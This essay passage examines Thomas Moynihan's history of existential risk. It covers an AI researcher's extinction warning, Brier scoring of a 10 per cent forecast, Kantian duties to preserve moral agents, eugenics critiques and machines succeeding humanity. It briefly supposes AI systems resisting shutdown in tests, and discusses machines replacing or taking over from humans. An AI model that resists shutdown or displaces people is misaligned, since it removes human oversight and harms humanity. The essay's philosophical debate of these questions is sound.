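Conditional prophecy is a more direct counterexample. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet walks into Nineveh and announces, "Yet forty days, and Nineveh shall be overthrown." He mentions no conditions, but the people fast and put on sackcloth, and God spares them. Jonah is furious, which supports Moynihan's remark that prophecies often describe what people want to happen to those they dislike. But the story is hard to reconcile with the rest of Moynihan's account, because the warning changed people's behavior, which changed the outcome.

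Medieval Christians followed the same pattern. Robbins describes how King Æthelred responded to a Viking invasion in 1009 with three days of national prayer, in which people fasted and walked barefoot to church. This did not stop the Vikings, who went on to burn Oxford, but it shows that certainty had not made these people passive.

Nineveh was only one city, however, and repentance cannot cancel the Last Judgement. Even so, Moynihan cannot say that belief in divine judgement generally leaves people with nothing to do.

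Anders called for "prophylactic" apocalypticists, who, as Dries and Walker explain, imagine the end in order to prevent it. They would be delighted to see their prophecy fail, whereas Jonah was enraged when God spared Nineveh. Even this role has a Christian precedent. Compact's *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World*, which applies his ideas to warnings from AI laboratories, likens Anders's task to that of the *katechon*, the figure in Paul's letters who holds back the end of the world.

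### A warning with a date

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Gilman (2026) writes in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction this decade above 10 per cent.

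Hubinger's statement is closer to a forecast than Coxon's because it gives a probability. Coxon wrote "could", so if everyone is alive in 2031 he can still say that it could have happened. Wulfstan gave his congregation no odds either. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) took the number literally, asking whether a pension was still worth having and pointing out that humanity's odds of survival were almost 90 per cent. The deadline is ambiguous, though easy to clarify, because people disagree about whether a decade ends in 2029 or 2030.

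Checking whether the number was right is much harder. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If humanity survives, a forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.01 and a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001. If humanity dies out, they score 0.81 and about 0.98, but nobody will be alive to calculate them. The smaller forecast will therefore have the better score whenever anyone can calculate it, whatever the danger really was. Nobody can check extinction forecasts the way a weather forecaster can check forecasts of rain, by looking back over a hundred days with a 10 per cent chance of rain and counting the wet ones.

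Any correction has to come before the deadline. Hubinger could say which developments he expects on the way to a catastrophe, such as AI systems that resist shutdown in realistic tests, and how much he would lower his estimate if they didn't appear. Without such details, his figure of 10 per cent may express only a feeling. The writer Denise Hearn suspects this, and Gilman agrees with her that Hubinger seems to have made the figure up.

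Moynihan's contrast can't settle that dispute, but it does show that Hubinger and Wulfstan fear different things. Wulfstan expected divine judgment, while the extinction Hubinger fears would involve no judge. Deciding whether 10 per cent is a sensible estimate requires evidence about AI systems, to which a historian of ideas has no special access. If Hubinger revises the estimate when that evidence changes, he is acting as a forecaster rather than a prophet.

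## What does the contrast change about how existential risk is framed today?

Even if forecasters agreed on the odds of extinction, that wouldn't settle whether anyone should try to lower them. Moynihan thinks the history of the idea helps answer that question. People who believed that the universe would replace every lost world had no need to guard this one. When they gave up that belief, they had to ask who would protect what they valued. Moynihan answers that only beings who can act for reasons can do so.

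### From history to duty

Moynihan argues, roughly, that a moral duty achieves nothing unless somebody can recognise it and act on it, and that nature will not reliably replace such beings if they die out. Humans are the only such beings we know of, and our choices now affect whether we survive. He concludes that anyone who takes any duty seriously has a reason to keep moral agents in existence, whatever else they think morality requires. He calls this "the imperative behind all imperatives".

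He compares older moral outlooks to classical mechanics, which physicists still use although they know it holds only within limits. Honesty and charity are still duties, but the people who taught them assumed there would always be people to practice them.

Morality needs moral agents, but deriving a duty to preserve them from this is harder than it looks. A referee must apply the rules fairly, but nobody has to keep football going so that referees can do so. If morality consisted only of rules against harming people, it would forbid killing everyone but would not require that people continue to exist. The argument works better for duties that set a goal, such as ending malaria, because people must survive to achieve it. Even then, a pessimist who thinks life contains more suffering than anything could justify has the opposite goal, so not every moral outlook implies a duty to preserve moral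 agents.

### Kant's self-given law

Moynihan looks to the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant for a firmer basis. Kant held that moral law comes from reason rather than from God, nature or custom. Suppose a woman is tempted to borrow money on a false promise to repay it. She could not will that everyone act on the same principle, because if everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them. She gives herself the law by reasoning, so no outside authority has to command her to be honest. But she can't choose any law she likes, because other rational beings who reasoned properly would reach the same one.

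If moral law comes from reason, extinction threatens its source. In an essay for TANK magazine, Moynihan quotes Kant's remark that without humans creation would be "a mere waste, in vain, and without a final purpose". He takes Kant to mean that without rational beings nobody could work at giving the universe a purpose, not that God made it for us.

Kant supports less of this than Moynihan suggests. Moynihan also cites a passage in which Kant says that merely maintaining humanity is not enough, because we must advance its "greater perfection". Kant is writing there about a man who neglects his talents, and by "humanity" he means the man's rational nature, not the human species. A duty to develop one's own abilities does not by itself imply a duty to make sure that there are people in the year 3000. Kant also did not think we were alone, and according to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on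 the History of Existential Risk*, a write-up of a 2021 interview, he was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the planets we can see was inhabited.

Still, the Kantian argument differs usefully from the usual consequentialist ones, which are based on the outcomes of actions. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than that between peace and the smaller war, because the survivors could still have nearly all of human history ahead of them. Others have tried to estimate how many people that future could hold. Beard and Torres report Carl Sagan's figure of 500 trillion over the next ten million years. Nick Bostrom's figure is larger because he assumes that people will settle other stars. If our supercluster of galaxies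 has 10 trillion stars and each can support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there in each century.

Some philosophers are unmoved by such numbers. Jan Narveson wrote that utilitarians should be "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". A Kantian can agree with him and still object to extinction, because it would end moral reasoning whether it prevented 500 trillion lives or only one generation.

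The philosopher Kritika Maheshwari, who reviewed *X-Risk* in 2022, thought this approach original and important in a debate that consequentialists dominate. But she pointed out that explaining why people care about extinction does not necessarily justify their efforts to prevent it. Moynihan's history can show how people came to see extinction as a tragedy, but whether they are right depends on the strength of the moral argument, regardless of when someone first made it.

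### Keeping history going

Moynihan has another argument that depends less on Kant. He told Radio New Zealand in May 2025 that universal suffrage would have seemed impossible two hundred years ago. Later generations corrected their ancestors' opinions about who should vote, and presumably some of our opinions are just as bad. We don't know which ones, so we need people after us to find out. "Keeping history going", as Moynihan puts it, protects good causes that nobody has thought of yet.

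Bostrom calls this the option value of civilisation. Someone who isn't sure whether an old painting is worth anything should not burn it, because she can burn it later but can never restore it. Bertrand Russell reasoned similarly in 1958, when he argued that even a worldwide totalitarian victory would be better than nuclear annihilation, because despotism could end, as earlier dark ages had, while extinction would be permanent.

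The philosopher Sidney Hook replied that Russell seemed to imagine "millions of souls extending into eternity waiting to be born". Hook said that he did not share this theology, and that if such souls existed, they might find bodies elsewhere. Moynihan answers that duty to future generations is "theology's opposite", because it concerns what happens in this world, and that Hook's talk of bodies elsewhere is much closer to religion. But Hook mentioned the waiting souls only to mock the idea. He was really asking how we can owe anything to people who, if we fail them, will never exist.

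Maheshwari raises a similar question about Kant. Respecting a person's autonomy makes sense when the person exists, but it is unclear whether merely possible people belong to the moral community. Moynihan could avoid some of this difficulty by saying that we owe it partly to people living and dead to keep humanity going. For example, a scientist who starts a hundred-year experiment has an interest in someone being around to read the result. But this duty would be weaker than the one Moynihan wants, because it would depend on what people happen to have started.

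### How far the duty goes

Maheshwari also imagines a case in which humanity could secure its future only by ending all non-rational life on Earth. If only rational nature has absolute worth, it is hard to see why this would be wrong, yet most people would find it abhorrent. Moynihan's later view, which counts other animals as well as people, gives him a reason to object. According to CSER, his next book is about how people discovered that present actions can "scar the entire future for life on Earth". But if animals have moral weight of their own, he has to explain how to balance their survival against that of reason, and Kant's theory offers little help with this.

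Her other case is a threat that humanity could survive only if some people gave up their lives. Kant condemned suicide, though he left open whether a man might go to certain death to save his country. He also forbade using anyone merely as a means, which on the usual reading rules out murdering one innocent person to save everyone else. A strict Kantian might therefore have to let humanity end. The imperative behind all imperatives would then be one duty among others, unable to override the rest.

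That limit may be an advantage, because someone who multiplies a small reduction in risk by Bostrom's estimate of the number of future people can justify almost any cruelty in the present, whereas a Kantian cannot. Moynihan doesn't clearly choose between the two views, since *X-Risk* also describes a "fight to maximise value", which is consequentialist language.

### Coming of age

Kant defined enlightenment as humanity's emergence from immaturity, and Moynihan treats the discovery of extinction as part of that process. Believers trusted God or the cosmos to put things right, as a child trusts an adult, and growing up means learning that nobody will. In *X-Risk* he describes humans as beings whose vocation is to free themselves from their own extinction. On this view, work on existential risk looks like the latest stage of a long inquiry rather than a fad, and hope means something people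 can act on, not confidence that all will be well.

Hear This Idea recounts that Moynihan, as a student of English, disliked the habit of using history to discredit modern beliefs and went looking for cases of clear progress. He found a good one in the discovery of extinction, since people now know that species die out permanently. But he also says that people were "bound to discover" the idea, which is an odd claim from a historian who warns against believing in inevitable progress.

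Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, objects that Moynihan left out eugenics, which would have spoiled the story. Harper says the word never appears in the book, although British eugenicists wrote constantly about the end of civilisation and of the species. In 1909 the physician Caleb Saleeby declared that "eugenics is going to save the world". In 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future in which growing embryos outside the womb had prevented a collapse caused by "the less desirable members of the population" having too many children. Moynihan describes Haldane's programme as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". The biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that without eugenics humanity would "gradually destroy itself".

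This is a serious omission, because some of these men fit Moynihan's description of maturity very well. Huxley did not expect God or nature to rescue the species. He believed that people had to take charge of the distant future, and he called man the "conscious trustee of Evolution". Moynihan could say that Francis Galton, who founded the movement, had not fully reached this maturity. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) explains that Galton wanted eugenics to take on the role of religion and speed humanity towards where it was already going. Huxley's warning is harder to dismiss in this way. The contrast between apocalypse and extinction distinguishes Huxley from a preacher, but it offers no way to tell a humane sense of responsibility from a brutal one.

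Harper is less convincing on Moynihan's own proposals. *X-Risk* says that the way to "maturity over extinction" is "the path of bioenhancement", and Harper takes this as a clear wish to rehabilitate eugenics. But a woman who takes a drug to improve her memory isn't deciding who may have children. The word "the" is more worrying, because if enhancement is the only path to survival, anyone who refuses it seems to endanger everybody else, and it becomes easier to justify forcing them to accept it.

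Harper does not think that people who study existential risk are villains, and he calls Torres's suggestion that Bostrom's philosophy could lead to genocide "rather hyperbolic". He notes that Haldane opposed imperialism and that Huxley spoke out against the Nazis. Despite his good intentions, Huxley showed poor judgement after the war when he told a crowd of about 18,000 people in New York that a few hundred atomic bombs might melt the polar ice and improve the climate.

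Moynihan does not seem to have replied to Harper. In an interview before the review appeared, he conceded that Enlightenment thinkers had often applied their universal ideals only to some people, with "tragic and criminal consequences", but said this was no argument against the ideals. The defence works for a philosopher who praised liberty and owned slaves. It works less well for eugenicists, because they were acting on the ideal of steering humanity's future rather than falling short of it.

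However, Moynihan has since withdrawn part of the book's ending. In his 2024 essay *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he says that when he wrote about cosmic imperatives and the triumph of intellect over nature, he may have stretched a sensible idea to meet a need that religion had left behind. The following year, in *The bookends of time*, he stressed that life in the universe had a beginning and must eventually die out. If so, humanity can only postpone extinction, and its duty must be to avoid an end that comes too early. Moynihan finds this "galvanising", because in a universe that never repeats itself some decisions are final. But since bad decisions will be final too, this is as good a reason for caution as for energy.

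### Catastrophes with survivors

Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, since humanity could also survive but permanently lose most of its potential. Beard and Torres describe how Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four groups. Several of these groups depend on the idea of posthumans, beings whom technology has enhanced far beyond human abilities.

| Bostrom's name | What happens | Is anyone left to understand the loss? | Can people or their successors still correct their values? |
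|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly | No | No |
| Crunch | Humans survive but can never become posthuman | Yes | Possibly, for as long as they last |
| Shriek | Posthumans arise, but in a very narrow form | Probably | Perhaps only within narrow limits |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses what we value | Perhaps at first | Less and less |

Moynihan's phrase "the ending of sense" works well only for the bang, or sudden extinction. Under a permanent world tyranny, people could still fall in love, tell stories and know that their rulers had wronged them. But as with extinction, no God, later cycle or successful revolt would ever make up for what they had lost, so the contrast with apocalypse still applies even though the phrase does not. Russell's reason for preferring despotism would not apply to such a tyranny, since he assumed that despotism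 could end.

The crunch causes the opposite problem. People in a peaceful world might never become posthuman but go on arguing, learning and correcting their mistakes for millions of years. Bostrom would count this as an existential catastrophe because he thought humanity's potential included much more. It is hard to see what has gone wrong by Moynihan's standard of keeping history going. Someone could accept everything Moynihan writes about extinction and still reject Bostrom's view of what humanity ought to become.

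The mismatch matters because a measure that makes extinction less likely could make tyranny more likely. Albert Einstein wanted a supranational organisation to be the only owner of nuclear weapons. That might have prevented a nuclear war, but if the organisation had turned oppressive, nobody could have matched its weapons. Moynihan touched on a similar trade-off in the Radio New Zealand interview. If the world becomes much more complex and coordinated, he said, "something like a loss of autonomy" will have to follow for individuals. Kant thought human dignity came from autonomy, so a Kantian cannot treat the loss of autonomy as minor, even if it helps humanity survive.

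### Machine successors

Maheshwari ends her review by asking whether humanity's potential would survive if a "superrational" artificial intelligence, as opposed to a superintelligent one, replaced human life. A superintelligent machine might be extremely good at achieving its goals but unable to judge whether it ought to pursue them. Kant would not have counted that skill as moral reasoning. But he thought the moral law bound every rational being, not only humans, so a machine that could grasp the law and act on it would have the same standing as a person.

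If the imperative behind all imperatives is to preserve moral reasoning, such machines could fulfil it after the last human died. This wouldn't permit them to kill us in order to take over, since murder would break the moral law they were supposed to preserve. The case is harder if people gradually stop having children and peacefully leave the world to machines that reason better than they did. A Kantian who cares only that reason continues would have no obvious objection. Anyone who thinks this would still be a terrible loss must value something about human beings besides their reason.

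Moynihan accepts part of this conclusion. He writes that history will continue as long as there are rational agents "of whatever sort". But he rejects the idea that intelligence must dispose of humanity to perfect itself, an idea he traces to Christian and Neoplatonist beliefs that perfection requires death. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who expected technology to produce a planetary mind, thought its arrival would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". In his vision, humanity's death completes history and the perfected mind compensates for the loss, so it is an apocalypse in Moynihan's sense even though everybody dies. Some people who now want to speed up AI development, whatever it does to humanity, describe a similar ending in the language of thermodynamics.

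Moynihan calls existential security an "inarguable priority", but he thinks it would be wrong to fix an AI's values permanently to what people believe today. If engineers in 1800 had built a powerful machine and permanently given it the morality of their time, it might still be defending slavery. He wants a world that is "survivable rather than solved", in which people and machines keep changing one another without reaching a final state.

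It is hard to tell correction from mere change. Suppose a machine reflects for a long time and concludes that animal pain doesn't matter. It may have discovered an error in our thinking, or it may have lost something we understand. If we let it act only on conclusions we already share, it can never correct us, but we may not survive its mistakes if it can act on any conclusion it reaches. People face the same problem with their descendants, but each generation has so far handed over the world gradually, and parents usually have years to argue with their children.
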